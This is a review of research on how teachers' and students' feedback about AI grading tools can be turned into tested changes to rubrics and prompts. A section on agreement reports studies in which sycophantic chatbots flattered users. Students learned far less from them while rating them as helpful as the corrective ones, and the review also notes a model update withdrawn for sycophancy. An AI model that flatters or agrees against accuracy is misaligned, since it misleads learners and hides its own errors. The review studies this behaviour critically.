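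Teachers sent 78% of the comments unchanged. The comments they edited averaged 48 words before editing, compared with 42 for those they left unchanged, and 41 words after. Teachers often replaced an explanation with a brief correction, which is easier to read but may leave out what the student needed. About half the teachers never edited anything, while the most active tenth changed around two-thirds of their comments or more. The logs don't show whether a teacher who sent a comment unchanged approved of it or barely looked at it.

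The proof course suggests that long feedback bothers people more when the student's work is correct. Mahinpei and colleagues asked 13 other teaching assistants to rank anonymous comments on the students' work, with the option of writing their own instead. In the 81 cases where both the graduate and the undergraduate had commented, the assistants ranked the model's comment first most often, 28 times, compared with 25 for the graduate's. In the 112 cases where neither human had commented, they preferred to write their own 60 times. They liked the model's detail when a proof had major errors, but when a proof was correct, they wanted to say very little and the model had still written a lot.

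In Washington, some teachers cared whether a comment sounded like them. A mathematics teacher said the tool saved time only if its comments matched how the teacher "would actually respond to student work"; otherwise the teacher had to redo them. An English teacher pasted the feedback into the platform's chatbot and asked for one paragraph "in teacher voice". A language teacher, whose students thought there was too much feedback, wanted to limit it to a few points.

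Teachers can rate the clarity of feedback without knowing whether students will understand it. In *Partnering with AI*, Scholz, Singla and colleagues (2025) asked eight German computing teachers to judge feedback on programs by invented students. The teachers gave the feedback, which no student had read, an average of 4.04 out of 5 for whether students would comprehend it and 3.84 for pedagogical soundness.

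In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, a 2026 study of more than 20,000 essay drafts by learners of English, teachers rated the AI's comments highly, and students gave more likes than dislikes. But the comments that teachers rated best were not reliably the ones that students liked. Teachers also disagreed with each other, and in some cases each teacher reviewed their own rating, stood by it and gave a reason. Some of these disagreements are probably real differences about how to teach, which no single revision of a prompt could settle.

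### The criteria teachers choose for themselves

CoTAL's designers decided what its teachers should judge, whereas Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026), in *Practitioner Voices Summit*, let teachers decide. Their two-day meeting in June 2025 brought together 61 American mathematics educators, most of them classroom teachers. Participants discussed their values, tried ChatGPT on a problem from their own work, and then wrote a rubric for judging AI tools. The researchers analysed rubrics from 55 participants, which contained 211 criteria in total.

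Of the 55 rubrics, 26 included accuracy, 26 included accessibility for different kinds of learners, and 27 included trustworthiness and transparency, meaning that a tool should cite its sources, give its reasons and say when it doesn't know something. One teacher's ideal tool "openly says 'I don't know' somewhat frequently". A teacher checking scores would find this very useful, because it would show which ones need a closer look. The faulty CoTAL explanations include no such warning and are worded as confidently as the correct ones.

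Other criteria concerned things a score can't capture. Awareness of the particular classroom and relevance to students' cultures each appeared in 23 rubrics, and 20 included whether students would still have to do the hard thinking. Only six of the 211 criteria (3%) were about the AI improving the teacher's own practice. The rest were written for an assistant that carries out the teacher's goals, much as one CoTAL teacher spoke of the AI doing the "legwork". This view could limit what a critique finds, because someone who sees the model as an assistant will check whether it followed the rubric but may be slower to ask whether a strange score points to a fault in the rubric.

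The discussions also show how arguing with colleagues can turn a teacher's vague complaint into a criterion that anyone can test. One sceptical teacher had asked ChatGPT for a word problem about social justice in Mexico and got one about unequal pay. He objected that it contained no real data. A colleague pointed out that most mathematics problems are made up, but he replied that real wage data existed and the tool could have used it. Another colleague suggested asking ChatGPT for its sources, which he did, and it listed a few general ones. He concluded that a good tool should provide sources without repeated prompting.

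These teachers were judging a general chatbot, mostly as a source of teaching materials, so their criteria don't apply directly to a grading tool. They were also fairly receptive to AI, with 74% choosing one of the two least sceptical points on a five-point scale. Several said they needed more time to write the rubrics.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the difference between the CoTAL and Washington teachers must come from the tasks. The CoTAL teachers judged one familiar task, with a prompt researchers had developed for it. The Washington teachers used a general platform for whatever they were teaching, from Spanish to programming. More than 60% of those surveyed said they could use the AI-drafted rubrics, mostly after minor changes. Nobody had first scored a sample of answers with these rubrics to find where they were hard to apply, as CoTAL's researchers do. Some of the scores that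 teachers found inconsistent may therefore have come from rubrics that two people would also have interpreted differently.

Who asks the questions could also matter. Cohn and colleagues were asking about their own system, and the two teachers, who had taught the associated curriculum for years, may have been reluctant to find fault. But in the Washington study, four of the fuller report's nine authors worked for Colleague AI and the teachers were paid volunteers, yet the teachers still criticised the scores. They did so even though those who answered the final survey rated their likelihood of recommending the platform at 8 out of 10 on average.

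How a question is worded may matter more than who asks it. If researchers ask teachers how a tool could be better, they will mostly hear about features it doesn't have. Khan and colleagues instead asked for a choice between specific scores and hid where each came from. Scholz and colleagues asked teachers what feedback they would give before showing them the model's, to give them a point of comparison. A teacher who has already decided that an answer deserves 2 points can more easily notice a bad argument for giving it 1.

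Teachers' critiques may also depend on whether they use a tool or only look at samples of its output. A teacher who uses the tool in class has to return the scores and justify them, and some students in Washington did ask for an explanation. The same teachers were more forgiving of the platform's conversation tool, where they complained mainly about long replies and tone. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the higher stakes of grading. Similarly, only one criterion at the summit reflected concern about the teacher's own voice, but Washington teachers who had to send comments to their own students were rewriting them.

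None of these studies varied the task, the setting and the questioning separately, so we can't tell how much each affects what teachers notice. Classroom use is probably the most important factor. For example, a teacher can discover that a tool scores some students out of 10 and others out of 20 only by seeing the whole class's results. The two CoTAL teachers read several answers in an interview, so they could not have discovered this however critical they were.

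## What do students notice, and how far can their judgement be trusted?

The two teachers in the CoTAL interviews found almost nothing wrong with the model's feedback, but students found more. Only students know whether a comment confused them or felt harsh. But a student who has just misunderstood a topic will find it hard to notice errors about it in the feedback.

### The CoTAL focus group

In Cohn and colleagues' focus group, 23 sixth-graders from one class read the scores and explanations GPT-4 had produced for their own answers about the rainwater diagram, then filled in a survey. Fourteen of them (61%) found the feedback helpful, and 15 (65%) trusted a language model to grade their future work accurately. Four could not name anything the model had done well. Because the group was so small, two students changing their minds would move either percentage by nearly nine points.

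Students most often praised the model for explaining how it had awarded points. One wrote that the feedback was helpful because "I didn't realize that I wrote rainfall instead of runoff". This comment is unusually good evidence because anyone can check it against the student's answer. Other students called the model honest or unbiased, but they were much less able to tell, because bias would show up as a pattern across many students' scores and these students were judging the feedback on their own work.

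The biggest complaint was that the feedback didn't give enough detail to improve a wrong answer. One student wanted the model to answer the question itself, "to show what a better response would be like". Others asked it to "be less harsh" and "stop repetition", or found the explanation a little long. Several students, like their teachers, wanted more feedback on what they had got right. These requests partly conflict, because adding a sample answer or praise would make the comment longer.

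The figure for trust is weak evidence of accuracy, because some students who thought the model had scored them too low still said they would trust AI to score their future work. The figure for helpfulness shows only that the feedback seemed helpful, because students filled in the survey straight after reading it, before they had tried to use it on another question.

### Similar complaints at university

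Older students complain about some of the same things. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 155 students on an introductory computing course. The students explained in plain English what short pieces of code did, and GPT-4 marked and commented on each explanation. Of the 97 students who described negative experiences or said they had none, 27 called the grader too strict. One had lost credit "for missing one word". There were another 16 comments about unclear feedback.

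The trial's main purpose was to see whether students would think better of the grader if they knew more about it. About half of them read that the grader had been tested on real students' answers, was about as accurate as human graders and graded answers on their overall meaning rather than particular words. They also saw an accuracy figure beside each question. These students rated the accuracy of their grading at 0.90 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 for the others.

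Both groups had the same grader, so the extra confidence came from the description. Students weren't necessarily wrong to believe it, but a designer could evidently make a grader seem more accurate without correcting any scores. The description didn't make students more willing to have the grader mark their exams, perhaps because they could already appeal to course staff about automated grades. It also made little difference to complaints about strictness, which came from 26% of the students who received it and 30% of the others. Since these complaints persisted despite the description, the rubric is worth checking.

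Students also care about seeing the reasons for a score. Kara and Yıldırım (2026), in *From black box to pedagogical partner*, followed 47 university students who used an AI grader for seven weeks, and found that clear explanations were decisive for trust. The students seemed to feel free of social judgement, which made it easier to fail and try again. Over time they moved from frequent trial and error to a more deliberate approach. Kara and Yıldırım take this as a sign that the students were absorbing the assessment criteria, but the students may instead have learned which wording gets high scores from the model. Telling these explanations apart would require a new task marked by a person.

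### The same feedback with a different label

Students may judge feedback partly by who they think wrote it. *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback* describes an experiment in which 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI feedback on an essay. One group believed it came from an AI system, and the other believed it came from an experienced teacher. The first group rated it lower on all seven scales, including accuracy and usefulness, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers treat the ratings as evidence of a bias against AI, although the sample is too small to establish one.

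The clearer result was that learners who thought the feedback came from AI made significantly more revisions, especially replacements. The researchers suggest that these learners worried less about being judged and felt freer to make their own decisions. We don't know whether the extra revisions improved the essays, because the researchers coded the revisions only by type and frequency.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite about effort. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) gave 148 adults a creative coding tutorial with feedback from the same language model. Some participants knew that the feedback came from AI, while others thought a human teaching assistant had written it. When feedback arrived after the same one-minute delay, participants who thought it came from a human spent 28% longer on the task than those who knew it came from AI, but they did not rate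 it as significantly more helpful.

The 28% result is tentative because it narrowly missed the stricter threshold that Morris and Maes set in advance to account for testing several outcomes. It also excludes the 23 of 50 participants who didn't believe that a human had written the feedback, so the groups being compared are no longer fully random. Those sceptics wrote shorter and simpler programs than people who knew they were getting AI feedback, and they were more likely to skim the feedback. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a school that passes off AI comments as a teacher's could do worse than one that labels them honestly.

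The two experiments produced conflicting results about which label makes people work harder. They involved different tasks and measured effort differently, so both results could be right. The ratings did not reveal the difference in behaviour in either experiment. Other research has found an effect on ratings. In a 2024 study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, cited by Morris and Maes, students thought less of feedback once they learned that AI had generated it.

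The CoTAL students knew they were judging AI and often called it ChatGPT, so their overall verdict may include some prejudice against AI, or some enthusiasm for it. Some of their specific complaints are less open to this bias. For example, whether the feedback repeats a sentence does not depend on who wrote it.

### Ratings and learning

Even an unprejudiced student can't easily tell how much a comment has taught them. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which 459 upper-secondary students wrote essays in English as a foreign language. Some received AI feedback before revising, while others received only a general instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect, but raised students' ratings of usefulness by 1.19, a very large one.

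The students were right that the feedback was useful, but their ratings would have been a poor guide to how useful it was. High ratings were also likely because the alternative was being told to revise the essay, and almost any comment on your own essay seems more useful than that.

Students can also prefer one kind of feedback when they apparently learn just as much from another. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions*, compared two kinds of feedback on a short lesson for 197 American college students. One group got fixed comments that educators had written in advance. The other got AI comments on their own answers, with a relevant lecture slide and optional narration. Students rated the AI feedback as clearer, more specific and more satisfying, and said it took less mental effort. Both groups improved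 on the test, with no significant difference between their results.

This doesn't quite prove that students learned equally well from both kinds of feedback, because a small difference could have gone undetected. The test also came at the end of a single session, so it could not have shown any lasting benefit of clearer feedback. But a designer who relied on the satisfaction ratings alone would have seen the AI feedback as a clear improvement in teaching.

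Learning also depends on what students do with the feedback. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports that learners found AI feedback helpful, but that the gains were small and varied with how inclined learners were to seek support.

Another problem is that many classroom ratings come only from students who chose to give one. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), an analysis of an AI tutor, had ratings for about 38% of the sampled submissions. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) found no sign that students thought less of feedback that teaching assistants had written with AI help, but this finding covers only the comments that students rated. Students who gave up halfway through a confusing comment may well not have rated it. The CoTAL focus group was small, but it included students who might never have volunteered an opinion.

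### Agreement feels helpful

Students could also prefer feedback that agrees with them when they are wrong. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested its effects on 24 undergraduates who were fairly new to machine learning. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that corrected their misconceptions and the other with one that agreed with them.

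With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the agreeable one, they achieved 5%, which was not significantly above zero. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 students didn't notice the difference in agreeableness.

Some students noticed that things had gone worse but blamed themselves, including one who thought the problem was their own uninformed questions. This is a concern for anyone who relies on complaints, because students who blame themselves for bad feedback have no reason to report it. Answers to more specific survey questions fit the results better. Students said that the corrective chatbot offered more alternative ideas and that they had improved more with it. In a focus group, "Did it suggest anything you hadn't thought of?" may be a better question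 than "Was it helpful?"

Bo and colleagues built the agreeable chatbot to be unusually bad, but people like agreement in ordinary conversation too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to give the most useful advice as their reason.

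Polite disagreement can apparently feel disrespectful, which complicates the request to "be less harsh". In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of the same model. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. People still gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most flattering version. However, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the tone or the disagreement.

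A student who finds a comment harsh may be objecting to its wording or simply to losing the point. Asking for gentler wording in the prompt may be enough to resolve the first complaint. The only way to satisfy a student who objects to the lost point is to award it, and CoTAL already had some tendency to overscore.

Two results from the same work are more encouraging. Making the model more flattering than its default did not significantly raise its ratings, so designers may gain little from doing so. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly, so a softer manner did no detectable harm on this simple writing task. However, another language model graded the emails, and the task may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

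### Are shorter comments better?

The CoTAL students' complaint about length has some support from a programming course at Aalto University in Finland. In *It's Complicated*, Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026) analysed what happened after students got an exercise wrong on their first attempt and received an AI comment. Longer comments went with worse results. For each additional 205 characters (roughly 35 words), the odds that the next submission was correct fell by about half. Students also needed about a fifth more attempts to reach a correct answer and took about a quarter longer to resubmit.

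These figures come from more than 4,000 comments and allow for differences between students and between exercises, but they don't show that long comments cause failure. A program with three faults needs a longer explanation than one with a missing bracket, and it is also harder to fix. That alone could produce the pattern. Mihaylova and colleagues did not vary length at random, and they could not tell whether students had read the comments. They say an experiment would be needed to settle the question.

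A comment's content may also matter, apart from its length. The course's two main kinds of comment were a guided hint about a single problem and a broader diagnosis with less guidance on the solution. Among comments of equal length and reading difficulty, the broader diagnosis was associated with fewer further attempts in all three periods of the study. It may therefore be a mistake to shorten a comment by saying less about the student's work. For CoTAL, repetition is the obvious first thing to cut, and removing it might leave room for the model answer that students wanted.

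Mihaylova and colleagues think it is worth testing designs that let students choose how much detail they get. But they cite a study by Santos and colleagues in which people preferred one set of explanations for programming errors even though they fixed the errors faster with another, so a format that students like would still need to be tested to see whether it works.

### What students can judge for themselves

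Nobody can overrule a student who says a comment was confusing. Even if a teacher finds the comment clear, it has failed at least one of the people it was for. The same is true of a tone that upset someone or an explanation too long to finish. One such report is enough to show that the problem exists, but only a larger sample can show how common it is. Neither is enough to show what to do about it, as the uncertainty about harshness shows.

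When students complain that a comment lacks a model answer or doesn't mention what they got right, anyone can check whether that is true. Finding out whether these additions would help students learn more would require testing whether they can then answer a new question without help.

Students most need someone else to check whether AI feedback is correct. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied a mock exam in introductory statistics at LMU Munich. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments for 70 students, using the instructors' solutions. In a later survey, 93% of those who had taken part rated the comments useful, but the researchers found errors in 7% of the comments, an average of more than two per student.

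These findings are compatible, since a student who gets about 34 comments can reasonably value them even if two are wrong. But the rating doesn't reveal the errors. Some were easy to spot, such as when the model rejected a correct answer of about 0.30 euros because the solution gave it as 30 cents. Others sounded convincing. In 30 comments, the model misread a variable for whether a household had any children as the number of children, and so misinterpreted the result. Of the 167 faulty comments, 137 were about answers that the student had got wrong, so the errors mostly affected students who had already shown some difficulty with the question.

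Students are also more likely to catch some errors than others. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which wrongly approving an answer was especially harmful because students found that error harder to detect. A student who loses a point unfairly has more reason to reread the comment than one who gains a point unfairly. Student complaints will therefore tend to make a model look too strict, even if it is too generous. When GPT-4 scored the Debugging Task without CoTAL's prompt, 19 of its 21 wrongly scored points were in the student's favour, and students in a focus group would probably have mentioned very few of them.

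Ippisch and colleagues also object that researchers often judge feedback by vague criteria such as helpfulness. They themselves check for specific features, such as whether a comment explains why an answer is wrong or suggests how students could check their own work. A teacher could check a sample of comments this way without asking students anything. This would show what the feedback contains, but not whether it is true or whether students learn from it.

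A student's complaint about a score is still useful because it identifies a particular answer to rescore. A student marked down for a missing word may have found a fault in the grader, or may have left out a word that mattered. A teacher with the rubric can usually tell which is true. To find points that were given by mistake, the teacher also has to rescore some answers that nobody complained about.

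## How does a complaint become a change to the question, rubric or prompt?

A complaint is usually about one answer, but an edit to the rubric or prompt affects how the model scores every later answer. Before editing, someone has to find out whether the complaint is justified, whether other answers have the same problem and what causes it. The designers' full process is to collect comments, group them, look for the cause, choose what to edit, test the edit and release it.

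### Collecting and grouping comments

Teachers' corrections are the easiest comments to collect because teachers make them anyway. FeedbackWriter, the system in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, uses GPT-4o to judge whether an economics essay meets each line of a rubric. A teaching assistant can reverse any judgement with a click, and the system logs the reversal. The assistants reversed about 11% of the judgements. They reversed almost none on some rubric lines and more on others, so a designer can see which lines to examine first. A reversal shows only that the assistant disagreed, so someone still has to read the essays to find out why.

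Interviews and focus groups give the reasons behind complaints but take a long time to analyse. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Qualitative Analysis in Participatory Design*, Potter, Serhan and colleagues used GPT-4o for part of this work. Nine college writing instructors tried a prototype of the Writing Analytics Tool, which gives students automatic feedback on their writing, and discussed it in two focus-group sessions. GPT-4o then labelled the comments in the transcripts and drafted themes, which the researchers checked, corrected and added to.

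The instructors wanted clearer and shorter feedback, more control over the settings, less administrative work and a simpler interface. The team redesigned the feedback display and the layout, let instructors set their own targets for the tool's writing measures, and connected it to the software colleges use to run courses. The instructors took part in only this phase of the design, so they did not get to judge whether the new version had addressed their complaints.

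Potter and colleagues warn that language models can produce themes that are too broad, or invent things that nobody said. They also cite research suggesting that such errors are hard to spot without an agreed list of labels to check against. Even an accurate theme may be too broad to act on. If the theme is "clearer feedback", for example, a designer needs to know which comment was unclear and what the student had written. Each theme should therefore stay linked to the original comments and answers.

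Counting comments can also hide a serious fault. In the Washington pilot, a marine biology teacher found that the tool had scored some 10-point work out of 20. In a list of themes, this might have been one comment among dozens about setting up the tool. But the error is easy to confirm and affects students' grades, so it should come first even if nobody else has mentioned it.

### Finding the fault

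A good first step in finding the cause is to have two teachers score the disputed answer separately, without seeing the model's score. If they disagree, the model is probably not the main problem. If they agree, they should each point to the words in the rubric that justify their score. Sometimes they will find they relied on something the rubric doesn't mention.

| What the teachers find | Likely fault | What to edit |
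|---|---|---|
| They can't agree on what a good answer would contain | Ambiguous question | The question, then the rubric |
| They agree, but only because they know what the class covered | Rubric relies on classroom knowledge | The rubric line |
| They agree on a convention that nobody wrote down | Missing guideline | The guidelines in the prompt |
| The rubric and guidelines are clear, but the model keeps misapplying them | Model error | One scored example in the prompt |
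| The score is right, but the comment is harsh | Unsuitable tone instruction | The instructions for writing comments |

The Vanderbilt group's question about what a rainwater diagram did well is an example of an ambiguous question. The human scorers needed three rounds to agree on it.

The Rules and Debugging Tasks are a more difficult case. Cohn and colleagues found that both the students and GPT-4 often confused absorption, the water the ground takes in, with the absorption limit, the most it can take in. They suggest using this finding to clarify the question, the rubric and the prompt. Defining the terms in the prompt would help only the model. If the question defined them, students would benefit too, but the task would be easier and teachers could no longer compare the results with those of earlier classes. If the task is meant to show whether students know the difference, the explanation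 belongs in the lesson.

### Rewriting a rubric for a reader who missed the class

FeedbackWriter's designers started with a rubric that instructors had written for teaching assistants, all of whom had taken the economics course and done well in it. GPT-4o had only the rubric's text, so the designers and instructors rewrote lines that depended on what the assistants already knew.

| Problem with the line | Before | After |
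|---|---|---|
| Doesn't say how much detail to expect | "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" | Explain why there is a deadweight loss, and mention that it is large because the government bought the excess |
| Refers to a lesson | Discuss the policy choices for externalities covered in class | List at least two policies, such as legal standards, taxes, tradable permits or production quotas |
| Uses a term without explaining it | Point out why the public good has free-riders | The same, with the explanation that free-riders benefit without paying |
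| Doesn't say which part of the essay it covers | "Identify the decision-makers in the example" | When discussing the article, identify those in the market who did not produce the socially ideal amount |
| Allows only one way to make the point | "Explain that farmers need water to produce" | Show that farmers demand water, or analyse how they are affected as consumers of it |

The word "thorough" in the welfare line leaves out what the analysis must cover. Welfare here means the total benefit that buyers and sellers get from a market, and deadweight loss is the part of it that a policy destroys. The assistants knew from the course that a "thorough" analysis covered the gains to buyers, the gains to sellers and the deadweight loss. A model without that knowledge might accept an essay that discussed only the deadweight loss. The new line describes what to write about the deadweight loss, but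 the gains to buyers and sellers would need their own lines.

Clearer rubric lines would have helped the assistants too. Five of them, interviewed before the researchers built the system, disagreed about a line that asked for a thoughtful and well-reasoned solution. One expected students to explain thoroughly why the solution would work, while another was satisfied if they named one. Writing down the expected depth for the model would also settle this disagreement among the assistants.

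A rubric should also state where exact wording matters. In the economics course, students had to describe two goods as "substitutes in consumption". The AI often accepted just "substitutes", but the instructors did not. They wanted exact terms in definitions and more freedom in analysis, where students could make a point in many ways. Making this distinction in the rubric would also help with complaints like that of the computing student who lost credit "for missing one word".

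Some evidence suggests that rewriting the rubrics worked. On first drafts, assistants reversed an average of 4.74 AI judgements per essay in the first assignment and 0.67 in the second. The researchers attribute the drop to clearer rubrics. But the topic also changed, and so did the assistants using the AI, because the two groups swapped conditions. The drop is so large that clearer rubrics probably helped, but scoring the same essays with the old and new rubrics would show how much.

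### Guidelines, examples and tone

Some rules don't belong to any single line of the rubric, such as CoTAL's instruction to ignore the order in which students list their three rules. In the university proof course, the model took off marks when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip. Adding a short list of those steps to the prompt would be the obvious thing to try.

If the rule is already in the prompt and the model still misapplies it, the designer can add a scored example. CoTAL's researchers do this only for recurring errors, and they add just one example because their earlier version overfitted. When an example is meant to show that an answer about trade-offs earns 2 points, the model may also pick up on the example's wording, length or final score.

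When a rubric has several points, such as the nine in the Rules Task, an example that corrects one point also shows the model a score for each of the others. Cohn and colleagues note that this can upset the balance between answers that earn a point and answers that don't. The safest response to a single odd error is therefore to correct that student's score, record the case and wait to see whether it happens again. But a mistake in the rubric, such as the wrong maximum score, needs fixing after one complaint.

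Some errors remain after these changes, such as the 3 points given to the student who wanted Morgan to test other amounts of rainfall. It may be better to send such answers to a teacher than to keep adding to the prompt.

How easily a designer can fix a complaint about tone depends on whether the tool scores and comments in the same step. CoTAL's model writes its reasons before its score, so an instruction to be gentler could make the scoring more generous. When a single prompt produces both, designers need to check the scores again after changing the tone. FeedbackWriter judges the essay in one step and writes the comment in the next, so designers can change the comment's tone without changing the instructions for the judgement. A designer who expects many complaints about tone has good reason to separate the two steps.

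### The arithmetic of an edit

An edit can correct some scores and make others wrong. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) measure these effects separately in *RUBRICWORLD*. The correction rate, *C*, is the share of wrong decisions that the edit makes right. The degradation rate, *D*, is the share of right decisions that it makes wrong. Their system calculates both rates at each boundary between neighbouring scores, where the decision might be whether an essay deserves at least a 4, but the same reasoning works for whole scores.

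If a share *e* of the scores is wrong before the edit, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = C\,e - D\,(1-e)$$

Suppose a model scores 100 answers and gets 20 wrong. An edit with *C* = 0.30 fixes six of them. If *D* = 0.025, the edit also makes two of the 80 correct scores wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, so the edit seems worth making.

The same edit does less good on a better tool, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct scores to break. These are the expected results for 1,000 answers, with *C* and *D* unchanged:

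| Scores wrong before the edit | Fixed | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 120 | 15 | +105 |
| 20% | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| 10% | 30 | 22.5 | +7.5 |
| 5.3% | 15.9 | 23.7 | −7.8 |

The last row uses the error rate that Cohn and colleagues report for CoTAL, 29 of 550 scores, or 5.3%. An edit improves accuracy only if *D* is less than *Ce*/(1 − *e*). When 20% of scores are wrong and *C* is 0.30, an edit lowers accuracy if it breaks more than 7.5% of the correct scores. At CoTAL's error rate and the same *C*, that limit falls to about 1.7%.

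*C* and *D* will change as a tool improves. The correction rate will probably fall, because designers fix the easy errors first. Designers can lower the degradation rate by writing narrower edits. But each successful change increases the number of correct scores that the next one could break, so a change that was worth trying in the first week may be too risky a year later.

Net accuracy also doesn't show how many students an edit affects. An edit that corrects four scores and introduces no errors raises net accuracy as much as one that corrects 40 and introduces 36, but the second leaves 36 students with a new error. Pu and colleagues describe how raising the requirements for a score of 4 can cause such errors. The change correctly lowers some overscored essays to 3, but it can also lower essays that deserved their 4.

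The effect of an edit can depend on earlier edits. In an illustration by Pu and colleagues, the same change to an essay rubric fixed 41 scores and broke 10 when it followed one earlier edit, but fixed 7 and broke 23 when it followed a different one. They don't claim to know how common such reversals are, but a designer who has tested two edits separately can't assume that they will work together.

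### Testing before release

Software developers guard against this kind of damage with regression testing, which means rerunning the same tests after every change. For a grading tool, the test is a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The set should cover every possible score and include ordinary answers, known difficult cases and the answers behind earlier complaints. None of these answers should appear as examples in the prompt. After an edit, the designer compares the old and new scores answer by answer, because overall accuracy could stay the same while many individual scores change.

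The test is also necessary when the model's supplier updates it. Cohn and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its GPT models because it was sycophantic. If a school graded with a model like that, its scores could become more generous even though nobody had changed the rubric. Pu and colleagues found that accuracy also depends on the choice of model. With the same original rubric, three models gave the correct score to 12.5%, 18.2% and 22.2% of a set of student essays.

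A small test set can reveal a disastrous edit but not a slightly harmful one. Pu and colleagues accept an edit only if there is statistical evidence that it fixes at least 80% of the errors it targets and breaks no more than 8% of the correct decisions at each boundary they check. In their illustration with three boundaries, this takes at least 73 human-scored answers. The model must have been wrong on 20 of them at the targeted boundary, and the edit must fix all 20 and break none of 53 correct decisions.

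It is hard to find enough errors when a tool is good. If a model scores 5.3% of answers wrong, people would have to score about 380 answers to find 20 errors, and those errors would not all be of the same kind. To show with 95% confidence that an edit breaks fewer than 1.7% of correct scores, they would have to test it on about 175 correctly scored answers and find that it broke none. CoTAL's test sets had 32 or 33 answers per task.

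Most schools won't have that many scored answers, but a teacher can check every score that an edit changes. If an edit changes eight scores out of 100, checking them takes a few minutes. The check won't prove that the edit is safe for later answers, but it may show that the edit is harmful, and the explanations may show why.

Designers who keep reusing the same test set may write edits that suit those particular answers. Pu and colleagues avoid this by judging each edit on new human-scored answers. A school could keep its fixed set to check that old mistakes don't return, and occasionally have teachers score a new batch to measure the tool's accuracy.

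Strict testing lowered QWK only slightly in their results. On the essays, accepting edits based on a prediction alone gave a QWK of 0.41 and made 14.2% of correct decisions wrong. Testing the edits and using the observed rates instead raised QWK to 0.46 and reduced that share to 7.8%. Requiring statistical evidence reduced it further to 3.2%, with a QWK of 0.45.

An edit that passes can go into use, but the designers should keep the previous version so they can restore it. They can also rerun the answers that prompted the complaint and tell the students whose scores change. Otherwise, the students who found the fault won't benefit from the correction.

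### How much of this can software do?

Several recent systems revise rubrics automatically. RubricWorld (Pu et al.) collects the model's errors at one score boundary and has a language model propose five edits. A second, smaller model predicts how many errors each edit would fix and introduce, based on the measured effects of earlier edits. The system then tests only the most promising edit and learns from the result even if it rejects the edit.

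RubricWorld had the best result in 20 of 27 comparisons with other methods. Its largest lead was on student essays scored from 1 to 6, where it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini from 18.2% to 46.7%, while the next best method reached 24.1%. But about 37% of the test essays deserved a 3, so giving every essay a 3 would have been twice as accurate as using the original rubric, and only about ten points less accurate than using the revised one. With the revised rubric, more than half the scores were still wrong.

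RubricWorld's large lead on the essays did not extend to two sets of short answers. On the first set, gpt-5-mini started at 73% correct and RubricWorld reached 81%, while GradeOpt, an earlier method that revises guidelines after looking at a mixture of errors, reached 83%. On the second, gpt-5-mini started at 8%, RubricWorld reached 39% and GradeOpt reached 35%.

Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, focus on grouping a grading model's errors by the correct score and the score the model gave. In one example, teachers had to analyse a student's mathematical reasoning, and 25 of the model's 42 errors were answers that deserved 0 but received 1. The model gave credit for vague phrases such as "some understanding". Their method, CARO, proposed a rule that such phrases receive no credit without specific evidence from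 the student's work, and checked whether the rule might make other kinds of error more common.

Chu and colleagues argue that a model asked to correct many different errors at once tends to write weak, general rules, which they call rule dilution. One error may call for more strictness and another for less, so the resulting rule corrects neither well. In their tests with GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was 78% with CARO, 70% with GradeOpt and 51% with the original rubrics. CARO also produced edits that addressed several kinds of error together, but 93% of the time the best final prompt came from an edit aimed at a single kind. This suggests dealing with one kind of complaint at a time when revising rubrics by hand, too.

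Average accuracy can again mislead a teacher into thinking a problem is solved. On one yes-or-no category in a physics task, CARO raised accuracy from 15% to 90%, but kappa stayed at about zero. This can happen when nearly all the answers belong to one group and the model learns to put almost every answer in that group.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) starts from the comments that experts write in the margins of a text, which are closer to what teachers produce than the scores used by RubricWorld and CARO. The method drafts a rubric from these comments, uses it to predict what the expert would write about other passages, then compares the predictions with the real comments and revises the rubric. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. One of the new items covered things the reviewer tended to praise, such as well-formulated limitations.

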